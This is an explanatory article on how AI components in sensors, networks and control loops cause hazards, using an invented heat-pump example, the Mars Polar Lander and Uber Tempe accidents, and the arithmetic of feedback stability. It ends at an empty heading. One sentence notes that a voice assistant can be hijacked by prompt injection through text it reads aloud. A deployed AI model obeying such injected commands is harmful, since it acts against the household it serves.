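# Risks of AI components in networks, sensors and control loops

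## How AI components are built into sensors, networks and control loops

An AI component is a part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes at least partly from a trained model rather than hand-written rules. Such components now process readings from cameras and thermometers, predict a city's electricity demand, and set the speed of motors. A typical product combines them with ordinary software, data from other companies, and equipment that moves, heats or switches something. Other automated systems then react to what the equipment does. A model that does well when tested alone can still contribute to an accident when it is combined with these other parts, so the subject draws on control engineering, safety engineering and computer security as much as on machine learning.

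A home heat pump can serve as an example. The product and its figures are invented, but the figures are realistic. Its maker has sold it to 100,000 households, and the same learned model controls every pump.

### The heat pump and its control loop

A heat pump uses an electric compressor to move heat from the outdoor air into the house. A sensor in the living room measures the temperature, and a small computer runs a learned model that forecasts how much heat the house will need over the next few hours. This setup is close to the general pattern in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), where a typical autonomous machine consists of sensors, decision and control logic, communications, and actuators (the parts that act on the world).

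Suppose the household has set the temperature to 20°C and the sensor reads 19.4°C. The model makes its forecast from the outdoor temperature, the hour and the record of how this house cooled on earlier nights. A short hand-written rule adds a little for the missing 0.6 degrees and sets the compressor's speed. The room warms slowly, and five minutes later the computer takes another reading and repeats these steps. A cycle like this, in which a controller measures a process, acts on it and measures again, is called a control loop.

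The loop can correct a badly wrong forecast when the sensor is right and the compressor has power to spare. Suppose the house loses 200 watts for every degree of difference between inside and outside. At 20°C indoors and 0°C outdoors, the pump has to supply 4 kilowatts of heat to keep the room steady. It delivers about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so the compressor draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts, out of a maximum of 2. If the model predicts 5°C outdoors when the true figure is 0°C, it forecasts a need of 3 kilowatts, and the house runs 1 kilowatt short. If the building stores 5 kilowatt-hours of heat per degree, it cools by about a fifth of a degree in the first hour. The sensor detects the drop, and the rule adds heat before the family notices.

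The controller acts on a process model, which is its estimate of the current state of the system it controls. Here, the model is that the room is at 19.4°C, the house is losing heat at its usual rate, and the compressor is running at the last commanded speed. If someone opens a window, the model is out of date until the temperature falls. Moving the sensor into sunlight makes the model wrong for as long as the sensor is in the sun. People also act on process models. An engineer in a grid control room who believes a power line is in service will act on that belief even if the line is out of service.

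### What each connection lets in and out

So far the pump has not needed an outside connection. The maker now adds a weather feed so that the pump can heat the house cheaply in the afternoon before a cold night. The feed brings in hourly temperature forecasts from an outside company, so a mistake at that company can now change the speed of the compressor. Each request also sends out the location of the house.

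A price feed gives the heat pump the cost of electricity for each hour of the next day, and the pump heats more in the cheap hours. The house sends almost no data back, but its pattern of consumption changes. The electricity retailer buys power according to that pattern, so the pumps' response to the price can eventually affect the price.

The connection to the maker's cloud servers carries more data. Each home's pump sends out temperatures, compressor speeds and fault codes, and anyone who held these data could work out when a family sleeps and when it is on holiday. The maker retrains the model on the data and sends a new version back overnight. This is the most powerful incoming channel because an update can change anything the pump's computer controls.

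The voice assistant uses a language model to turn a complaint about the cold into a command that raises the target temperature. Anyone within earshot can give it commands, and commands may also come from text in a message that the assistant reads aloud, an attack called prompt injection. The assistant also receives the pump's status and may send it to the servers of yet another company.

The electricity grid has been part of this system from the start, but it is easy to overlook because the connection is a power cable rather than a data link. One compressor drawing 2 kilowatts is too small to matter to a grid operator, but a hundred thousand at full speed draw 200 megawatts, as much as a modest power station produces. On the 0°C evening above they draw about 133 megawatts, so the operator would have to find another 67 if they all went to full speed together. The operator forecasts demand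 with its own model, trained on these homes' past consumption. When the pump maker sends out an update that shifts heating from evening to afternoon, part of that training data no longer reflects future demand, and this can happen without any communication between the two companies.

Engineers call this arrangement a system of systems, which is a set of separately owned or run systems that depend on one another. The household, the pump maker, the weather company, the retailer and the grid operator each manage their own part. The grid operator's control-room computers and substation controllers are operational technology, meaning computers and networks that monitor or run physical equipment. The pump's computer also fits that definition, even though it is part of a household appliance.

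### Where an AI component can sit

In the heat pump, the learned model forecasts. Other products put the model in a different part of the system, and its position affects how far an error can spread before a person or a conventional component has a chance to catch it. According to guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, predictive models are mostly used near the equipment and language models mostly in the business offices.

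Perception turns raw signals into a description, such as "cracked insulator" from a photograph of a pylon. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reported that utilities in New York State use AI to inspect their facilities. This use is common. In a Deloitte survey, inspection was among the applications with the highest level of deployment, along with condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management. An error in perception directly enters the process model of whoever relies on the description. If the AI misses the crack, the maintenance crew, or the software that schedules it, takes the insulator to be sound.

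One example from 2026 is Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, which has partnered with Google to shift to AI-driven forecasting. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* follows the project. A demand forecast doesn't control equipment directly. People and scheduling software use it to decide which power stations to start, and they may not catch an odd figure.

Direct control removes that intermediate step, and the model's output sets a motor, a valve or a brake. Waymo's driverless taxis, which carried paying passengers in several American cities in 2025, are the clearest example. In industry, many organisations spent 2025 experimenting with AI of all kinds and would move from pilots to production in 2026, according to Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), a vendor's report that draws on 1,000 operational leaders in 19 countries. Electricity grids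 are cautious about direct control. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) of AI's "potential" to improve dispatch and real-time control, which suggests that this use is still planned. Aguirre and Skinner, in *Market Insight*, an analysis for the research firm Verdantix, expect AI in grid operations to grow only where it strengthens the operator's control.

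A model can also advise a human operator. In March 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an electricity industry research body, demonstrated such a tool, aLLarMa. An operator types a question in plain English about a substation's alarms, and the tool returns a table, a diagram of the affected equipment and an explanation written by a language model, longer for novices and shorter for experts. The latest version also suggests basic actions. EPRI (2026) promises that the design will "eliminate hallucinations", meaning plausible but false answers. This is a strong promise for a tool that EPRI has opened for testing, and its slides include no results from a live control room. The operator still gives the command, but bases it on a process model that the software helped to form.

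Last, an AI component can help run the computer network that carries all the other data. It might monitor the traffic between pumps and servers and cut off any connection that looks abnormal, so a false alarm could disconnect a working sensor. Many companies are interested in such tools, but few have deployed them widely. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey in which 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning AI for the cybersecurity of operational technology, but only 7.9% were using it for several such purposes. Nozomi sells security products for these networks and co-sponsored the survey, so it had little reason to understate the interest.

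### How a learned part differs from a conventional one

An old thermostat's complete specification is to turn the heat on below 19.5°C and off above 20.5°C, so an engineer can check every case in a minute. For a learned component, as the National Academies explain, the data specifies correct behaviour, and since nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, the specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples will get a response between the two correct ones. Suppose a heat pump's model has learned from winters that never went below −5°C. On a night of −12°C it will still produce a number. Safety engineers ordinarily say a component has failed when it does not meet its specification, but this model's specification does not cover −12°C, so it is hard to say whether the number is a fault.

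The errors of a learned component also depend on context. Training favours common situations over rare ones, and a model can learn to rely on the wrong clue. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. An average error rate hides this dependence on context. Suppose the pump's forecast is good in 99% of the hours of a year. The other 1% comes to about 88 hours, which would do little harm if spread over the year. But if unusual cold causes the errors, they fall together, over about three and a half days in the worst week of the winter. Ideally, the pump would detect conditions unlike its training data and switch to a simpler method, but if that check also relies on a learned component, it will make mistakes too. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes the same weakness across critical infrastructure,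 arguing that AI built for uncertainty that statistics can represent struggles in a crisis that goes beyond its training assumptions.

Finally, a learned part can change after it has gone into service. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) would deal with a dangerous heat pump in an American home. Its staff report *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021) lists among its concerns that a system may evolve "as it adapts to data and over-the-air updates", and proposes asking of every such product whether the next iteration is still safe and reliable. Speakers at the agency's forum that year said that investigators may have trouble evaluating a product after an accident if it has kept changing. Freezing the model does not solve the problem, at least for a machine in an open environment, where the National Academies regard continual retraining as a requirement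 because new kinds of objects and situations keep appearing.

Conventional software also has gaps in its specification and receives updates, so AI components differ from it only in degree, though the difference is large. A programmer who changes a thermostat's threshold can identify the line of code and the cases it affects. Retraining a model can change its response to almost any input, including inputs nobody meant to affect, so test results for the previous version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

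### How far AI has entered critical infrastructure

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They argue that the United States is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks, and compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they still struggle with. AI in turn depends on data centres, power, water and telecommunications. For example, the servers that retrain the heat pump's model may well draw power from the same grid as the pumps.

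In 2025, 34% of electricity and utilities companies in the EU used at least one AI technology, against 20% of all companies, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* put the share among electricity, gas and water suppliers at 9% in 2021. The two groupings may not match exactly, but the rise is steep. These figures count any use of AI, so a water company whose staff draft letters with a chatbot is counted the same as one with a learned model in its pumping station.

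Surveys that ask about particular uses point to forecasting and maintenance. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use AI for demand forecasting and 53% for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring. Together with the grid operators' caution about real-time control, this suggests that most AI in the power sector still acts on equipment through people and schedules. It is less clear how well those people can check the AI. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that few utilities could work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done with them and why.

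New York's Public Service Commission decided in September 2026 that the state's utilities must report on their AI operations twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). An appliance maker would not have to report, even if it used a single AI model to control 200 megawatts of compressors in private homes.

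## Accidents in which no component fails

Product testers mostly check parts. They test whether the sensor reads correctly, whether the compressor responds correctly to commands and how often the model's forecast is right. A system can pass all of these checks and still injure someone, because a hazard can arise without any part failing.

### Failures, hazards and emergent properties

A component fails when it does not do what its specification requires. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions. A loss is an outcome the people responsible will not accept, such as an injury or a power cut. Failures and hazards can each occur without the other.

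Suppose the heat pump's maker programs it to warm the house to 22°C in the afternoon and then pause from five until ten in the evening, when electricity costs most. When it is 0°C outside, the house described earlier cools to 18°C by ten, which the maker accepts. One evening a visitor opens the windows at five and leaves them open for an hour, during which the house loses heat five times as fast as usual. By ten the room is at about 15°C, which puts the woman who lives there in danger because she is 88 and ill. No component has failed, since the sensor read correctly all evening, the weather and price data were right, and the compressor stayed off as specified.

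A component failure that morning would have made the house safer. If the pump's internet connection had broken, the pump would have received no prices and would not have paused. The room would have started the evening at 20°C, and once it cooled, the pump would have run at full power and brought it back to about 19°C by ten.

Safety is an emergent property, meaning that a whole system has it but no part has it alone. The same pump with the same settings would be harmless in a house of healthy adults, so nobody could find the danger by inspecting the pump alone. An engineer can, however, measure a single part's reliability, which is how dependably it meets its specification. *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay by DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, argues that reliable parts can be necessary for safety but are not sufficient.

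### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander began its descent on 3 December 1999, and controllers never heard from it again. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), written by a review board at JPL, which managed the mission, concludes that the engines probably stopped too early. The board had "little doubt" about this cause, but it could not exclude others because the lander sent no data during the descent.

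The craft had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor that switched on when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The software therefore cut the engines as soon as any leg showed contact in two readings in a row, 10 milliseconds apart. But the legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, while the craft still hung from its parachute, and the movement could switch a sensor on for a moment. In most of the tests that JPL describes, this false signal lasted long enough that the software could record it as a touchdown of that leg. It always did so if the signal lasted 20 milliseconds or more, because the signal then covered two readings.

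At 40 metres, the radar enabled the software to act on a touchdown. The software first checked for broken sensors, counting any sensor that was on at that moment as broken. The false signal had ended long before, so every sensor passed. But no line of code had erased the record of a touchdown, so the software cut the engines. The lander was already falling at 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22, instead of the planned 2.4. One extra line of code, resetting the record at each reading, would have prevented this, and engineers added it to the next lander's software.

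The sensors behaved as such sensors usually do, and the engines responded correctly to their command. The lander's software could not handle the brief, intermittent signals that a working sensor normally produces, although engineers had tested it with a sensor stuck permanently on. In that test, it marked the sensor as bad, ignored it and shut the engines down properly when another leg touched the ground.

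Before the landing, a team of more than 50 specialists had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of loss, but they were satisfied with the contractor's description of the software and its tests. The flaw was discovered later by accident, during a test of the next lander, when an engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised that the engines stopped anyway.

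### Perrow's normal accidents

Fifteen years before the lander's descent, the sociologist Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), had argued that some systems will have accidents whatever their operators do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In any large system, some small faults are always present.
2. In some systems, parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not foresee.
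3. In some systems, a change in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.
4. In a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody understands in time.
5. Such a system will therefore have accidents, however good its operators are.

Perrow calls the property in the second premise interactive complexity. The essay *When accidents are normal* quotes his definition, in which components interact "outside the normal production sequence, either by design or not by design". In one example, a commercial aircraft caught fire after an accident involving its coffee maker. Collins recounts in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* that the fire reignited twice and the crew could not dump fuel. They landed at night, 21,000 pounds overweight, without landing flaps, reverse thrust or a working antiskid system. The brakes caught fire and the aircraft ran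 off the end of the runway. Installing a coffee maker is a simple job, and few people would expect it to affect the brakes.

The third premise describes tight coupling, which Perrow defines as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items". A product can be tightly coupled to one system and loosely coupled to another. The heat pump is loosely coupled to the room, because a house takes hours to cool and somebody has time to notice. It is coupled much more tightly to the electricity grid, where supply has to match demand at every moment.

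Operators cannot easily rescue a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling requires rehearsed responses, carried out immediately under central command, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise. Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both. He also had little faith in adding alarms and safeguards, because each adds parts that can interact. He points out that tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown.

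Perrow does not use "normal" in his title to mean frequent. An Ohio University *Book Review* quotes his comparison, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." His typical accident differs slightly from the lander's. Several parts fail, each in a trivial way and each with a backup, and the combination causes the damage. The lander's accident did not require any part to fail, so it fits his second and third premises better than his first.

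### High-reliability organisations and the difficulty of testing the theory

From the 1980s, researchers on high-reliability organisations studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that handled dangerous, complicated work for years with few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks, and a culture in which junior staff could stop an operation that looked wrong. If such organisations can manage complexity and tight coupling, Perrow's fifth step does not follow. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on an American patient-safety site, calls his theory more pessimistic than high-reliability theory because, according to it, a major accident becomes more likely over time whatever precautions people take.

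Perrow's defenders can answer that a few good decades do not rule out a rare disaster. They can also dispute examples such as air traffic control. Perrow himself wrote that better organisation and technical fixes had reduced both its complexity and its coupling, so his theory would predict its good record. This is a fair point, but it also means that people can change the two properties, so "inevitable" can describe only a particular design, not a whole industry.

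Normal accident theory is also open to the complaint that it is hard to test. If a good safety record is taken as proof that a system was never very complex or tightly coupled, no record could count against the theory. The definition of a system accident causes a similar problem. According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, an accident counts as one if the designers had not anticipated how the failures would interact, and people usually decide that after the accident, when they have a reason to say that nobody could have known.

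Perrow's theory ranks systems by their risk of accidents, and that ranking can be tested. Researchers could score a set of plants for complexity and coupling before looking at their accident records, then check whether the high scorers had more accidents of the kind Perrow describes. The claim that such accidents are inevitable adds little to this prediction. Any accident with a fixed yearly chance above zero will happen eventually, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million, and a safety engineer needs to know how large the chance is. Perrow's lasting contribution is probably his design advice, which is to remove connections and add slack before adding another alarm.

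### Safety as a control problem

The MIT engineer Leveson is more hopeful in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). She treats safety as a control problem rather than only a failure problem. Her accident model, STAMP, which she set out at length in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), starts from constraints on what the system may do, such as a limit on the pressure in a reactor. Controllers, which may be software, operators, managers or government inspectors, enforce the constraints by acting on a process and receiving feedback about it. A loss occurs when the parts interact in a way that breaks a constraint, whether or not a part such as a valve has failed.

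Each controller acts on its process model, so an investigator using STAMP asks what state of the system that model showed, and why. The Mars lander's software registered a landing when the craft was still 40 metres up. In the cold house, the pump's process model was right, since the sensor read 15°C, but the maker had given the pump no command for that situation. Both problems can be fixed without more reliable parts. For the house, a suitable constraint would be that the room must never fall below 17°C while someone is at home, with a rule that ends the pause if it does.

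Leveson applies the model to the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. It did react, and it produced gas. Liquid then rose too high in a separation vessel, so an automatic protection system shut the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. The shutoff was meant to keep liquid out of the flare, but it also trapped the gas. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people. According to Leveson, the protective equipment worked as designed until the vessels burst.

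Investigators who use the model also look further up the organisation. Tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the composition of the manufacturer's catalyst changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell sites. The operators had written their own start-up instructions without review by safety engineers, and government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right documents. An investigation that stopped at the operators' decision to add heat would have left these problems uncorrected.

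STAMP shares a weakness with Perrow's theory. After any accident, an investigator can name a constraint that somebody should have enforced, so "inadequate control" fits every case and no accident could refute the model. Leveson's answer is that the model supports a method for finding hazards before an accident, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), whose findings can be compared with those of older methods. The model should be judged by those comparisons rather than by how well it explains past accidents.

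### Whether every such accident is a failure of specification

A sceptic may say that something did fail in all these cases, namely the specification or the design. The lander is good evidence for this. Its system requirements forbade any use of the touchdown data until 12 metres above the surface, which engineers later changed to 40. JPL found that this requirement was missing from the document the programmers worked from. The software met that document but not the system requirements, and the board wrote that the software "was not properly implemented". *Perrow's \`System Accidents'*, a short commentary on an aviation case, adds that the interface between two parts can properly count as a part. On that view, the part of the lander that failed was the interface between its legs and its software.

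The sceptic is largely right about the word "failure", and people who study these accidents accept much of the argument. Leveson attributes most losses involving software to errors in the requirements, and DNV counts missing or incorrect requirements among the most common causes of unsafe behaviour. But the word causes practical trouble if it leads engineers back to the usual remedies for failures, which are better parts and more spares.

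On the lander, spare sensors made things worse. They reduced the risk of missing a real touchdown but increased the risk of signalling a false one. In two tests under Mars-like conditions, three of the six leg deployments gave a false signal that would have stopped the engines. If each leg has a one-half chance of doing this, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three legs does it is 1 − (½)³, or seven in eight, compared with one in two for a single sensor. Six deployments are too few for a firm estimate of the size of this increase.

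Interfaces can be counted as parts without harm, as long as someone inspects them. There can be many, since *n* parts have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 parts have 45 pairs and 40 parts have 780. Some hazards also involve more than two factors. The hazard in the cold house required a tariff, an open window and a frail resident, and no engineer could have tested that combination before someone had thought of it.

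The objection is even weaker for learned components, because it assumes that somebody could have written the right specification. The National Academies noted that a learned component's specification is always incomplete. Incompleteness therefore doesn't distinguish the learned components involved in accidents from those that have never harmed anyone.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and found that the system had repeatedly changed its classification of the woman.

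| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
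| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of where the woman had been. It then predicted her path as if she had just appeared, and it treated an unknown object with no history as stationary. The system could have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Its designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way.

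The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. The system was meant to check the danger during the delay while the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator. After the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and in that case the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the impact. The system sounded an alarm and began to plan a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

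Besides the delay, Uber had limited how quickly the braking could build up, and this also mattered. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, about 22 metres remained when the system recognised the emergency. Immediate braking at the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour. With the limit on build-up, the car would still have been doing about 35, even without the delay.

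While driving, Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. The two companies said that the radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that there was no way to choose which of two sets of commands the brakes should follow. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in Britain, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

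The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

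Only some of this was component failure. The car reported no sensor faults, and its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The equipment correctly carried out design decisions to discard her tracking history, suppress action for a second and switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Classifying a pedestrian as a vehicle was an error, but Uber was testing a system still in development and expected such errors, so whether it was a component failure depends on a specification that hardly anyone could have written. The operator's failure is the clearest, because company rules required her to watch the road and banned phones.

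Unlike the lander accident, the Tempe crash involved a human failure, which was foreseeable and which the design allowed to remove the last protection. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one about five months before the crash, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators. The NTSB notes that research consistently finds people very poor at watching an automated system for its occasional failures.

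### Why a more accurate model may not make the system safer

Better software would probably have saved the woman in Tempe. Uber later simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, which kept an object's history and allowed for people crossing anywhere. The simulated car braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. A more accurate component helps if everything else stays the same, but other things often change with it.

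According to the NTSB, the better an automated system works, the more likely its operator is to become complacent and miss a failure. Safety therefore depends on the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that the operator misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driving system makes 100 dangerous errors in 100,000 trips and an alert operator misses 5% of them, which leaves 5 accidents. Engineers then improve the system until it makes only 25 such errors in the same number of trips. If the operator, who now rarely sees an error, misses half of them, there are between 12 and 13 accidents, more than twice as many as before. In general, if errors become four times rarer, safety improves only if the share that the operator misses grows less than fourfold.

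More accurate data can also do harm when the rule that uses them is wrong. Suppose the Mars lander had recorded the state of each leg more accurately by reading its sensors every millisecond instead of every ten. If the rule still required only two readings in a row, a false signal lasting 7 milliseconds would have stopped the engines. The real software could never have counted a signal that short, because its readings were 10 milliseconds apart.

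Companies may also use up an improvement by cutting a safety margin elsewhere. Uber moved to a single operator in each test car after a new tablet simplified event logging, which let it put more cars on the road. Similarly, the heat pump's maker might use a better forecast of how each house cools to warm the rooms to 21°C instead of 22°C before the evening pause, saving its customers some money. On most nights nobody would notice, but on the evening when the windows were open, the room would be below 15°C by ten o'clock.

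## Feedback loops and how they become unstable

The heat pump recovers from a bad forecast because it keeps measuring the room and adjusting the heat. Each adjustment has to be about the right size and come soon enough. A control loop that reacts too strongly, or reacts to old readings, can turn a small disturbance into a large one even when its sensor, software and compressor all work as specified.

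### Correcting and amplifying feedback

Feedback occurs when a system's output returns to it as an input. In correcting (negative) feedback, a deviation causes a response in the opposite direction. For example, when the room cools, the heat pump adds heat. In amplifying (positive) feedback, the response increases the deviation. For example, frost on the pump's outdoor coil slows the flow of heat from the air, which makes the coil colder, so more frost forms. The pump has to stop heating from time to time to melt the frost.

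Feedback can pass through a physical process, as when the compressor warms the water and a thermometer measures the result. It can also pass through training data, when a model's outputs change how people and machines behave, their behaviour enters the data, and the maker retrains the model on those data. A data loop doesn't appear on wiring diagrams and may take months to complete, whereas a physical loop may take seconds or minutes, but much the same mathematics applies to both.

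### Gain and delay

Inside the heat pump, a second and faster loop controls the temperature of the water that goes to the radiators. Suppose the pump's computer checks this temperature every five minutes. Let x[k] be the deviation from the target at check number k, in degrees. At each check, the controller adds or removes enough heat to cancel a fraction K of the deviation it has measured. K is the loop gain, meaning how strongly the loop responds to a given deviation. If the measurement is d steps old, the deviation develops as follows:

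x[k+1] = x[k] − K·x[k−d]

With no delay, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − K, where K is the gain. A gain of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the deviation. A gain of 1.5 overshoots and turns +1 into −0.5, but the deviation still shrinks. At a gain of 2, a deviation of +1 alternates between −1 and +1 forever, and above 2 each swing is larger than the last. The loop is therefore stable for gains between 0 and 2, meaning that it returns to its target after a disturbance.

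Delay lowers this limit. Suppose the readings are one step old, the gain is 1, and the water suddenly becomes a degree too warm. The first correction uses a reading from before the disturbance, so it does nothing. The deviations then run 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and so on without end. At the third number the water is exactly right, but the controller is still reacting to a reading of +1 and takes away another degree. The limit with a one-step delay is therefore 1. In general, the loop is stable for gains between 0 and

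2 cos(dπ/(2d+1)),

which is 2 with no delay, 1 with one step, about 0.62 with two and about 0.15 with ten. The formula comes from looking for a swing of constant size, x[k] = zᵏ, where z is a complex number of length 1. Substituting this into the loop gives zᵈ(1 − z) = K. Since K is real and positive, the left side must have an angle of zero. The smallest angle of z that achieves this is π/(2d+1), and the limit is then the length of 1 − z.

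Now suppose the maker saves money by replacing the thermometer in the water pipe with a learned model that estimates the water temperature from the compressor's power draw and the refrigerant pressure. The model is as accurate as the thermometer when the temperature is steady, but it needs five more minutes of data, so its readings are two steps old instead of one. The gain stays at 0.8. The table shows the deviation after a sudden disturbance of one degree.

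| Step | No delay | One-step delay | Two-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.76 | −0.60 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −1.56 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −0.38 | 2.15 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −3.20 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 4.55 |

With the old thermometer the loop settles. With the learned sensor, each full swing is about twice as large as the one before.

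In a real pump the swings would stop growing when the compressor reached its maximum. If the circuit holds 100 litres, cancelling 0.8 degrees in five minutes takes about 1.1 kilowatts of extra heat. On the 0°C evening described earlier the pump has only 2 kilowatts to spare, so it is already at full power when the water is 1.8 degrees too cold. The temperature would end up swinging between roughly 3 degrees too warm and 4 degrees too cold, with the compressor alternating between full power and idling. Lowering the gain to 0.4 would stop the swings but slow the response. Somebody would have to notice the delay first, though, and comparing the two sensors in water at a steady temperature would not reveal it.

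### Several controllers acting on one process

Two control loops that are each stable alone can be unstable together. Suppose the same water circuit also has an electric booster heater with its own controller. Both controllers have a gain of 0.6 and readings one step old, so each is well below the limit of 1. But each independently corrects 60% of the deviation, so together they correct 120% of it. After a one-degree disturbance, the deviations are 1, 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52 and 1.91 degrees, and the swings keep growing. With either controller alone, the last figure would be −0.06, so the two manufacturers would not find the problem by testing their products separately.

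*A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (2026) describes a design exercise for a fusion device in which one loop controls the electric current in the plasma and another controls the plasma's radial position. Each loop performed well when the other was switched off. With both running, the plasma's simulated response overshot and oscillated widely because each loop disturbed the other. Adding a term that responds to the rate of change fixed this by damping the oscillations.

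The disturbance can also spread to a controller whose settings have not changed. *Influence of Controller Tuning on Cascaded Flexibility Provision with Feedback Optimization* (2026) studies electricity grids in which controllers are arranged in a hierarchy, each steering the power flow at its own voltage level. Raising one controller's gain from 0.05 to 0.5 made its power flow oscillate. The flow steered by the controller above it also oscillated, although that controller's gain stayed at 0.02.

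The controllers in these two cases follow designed rules. Controllers that learn may also become unstable, even though they can adapt to one another. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulated 240 agents that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action will bring. It tested delays of 0 to 30 steps in the response that restrains the agents, and repeated the simulation with 50 random starting points. The share of runs that ended in runaway rose steadily with the delay, by 62 percentage points in all.

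Simpler agents that only reacted, without learning, were stable in every run with no delay but lost that stability when a delay was added. The learning agents were close to oscillating even with no delay, because they kept exploring other actions. The simulation was abstract and its settings made instability likely, so the 62-point figure does not transfer to pumps or power stations. The effect is in the same direction as in the simple loop above and is some evidence that adaptation can use up a system's margin of stability.

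Such conflicts can occur in mobile phone networks, because the Open RAN standard lets operators install control apps from several vendors in one network. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) lists the standard's categories of conflict. A direct conflict arises when two apps set the same parameter, and an indirect conflict arises when they set different parameters that influence the same area of the network. An implicit conflict is not obvious from the settings.

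An operator can give one app priority and reject the other's commands, which in the water circuit would bring the total gain back from 1.2 to 0.6. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) tests a way to handle a common conflict of this kind, between an app that manages coverage and one that saves energy. The method starts only after another component has used a catalogue to detect the conflict, so it could easily miss a conflict that nobody has catalogued.

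### What engineers can prove about a neural-network controller

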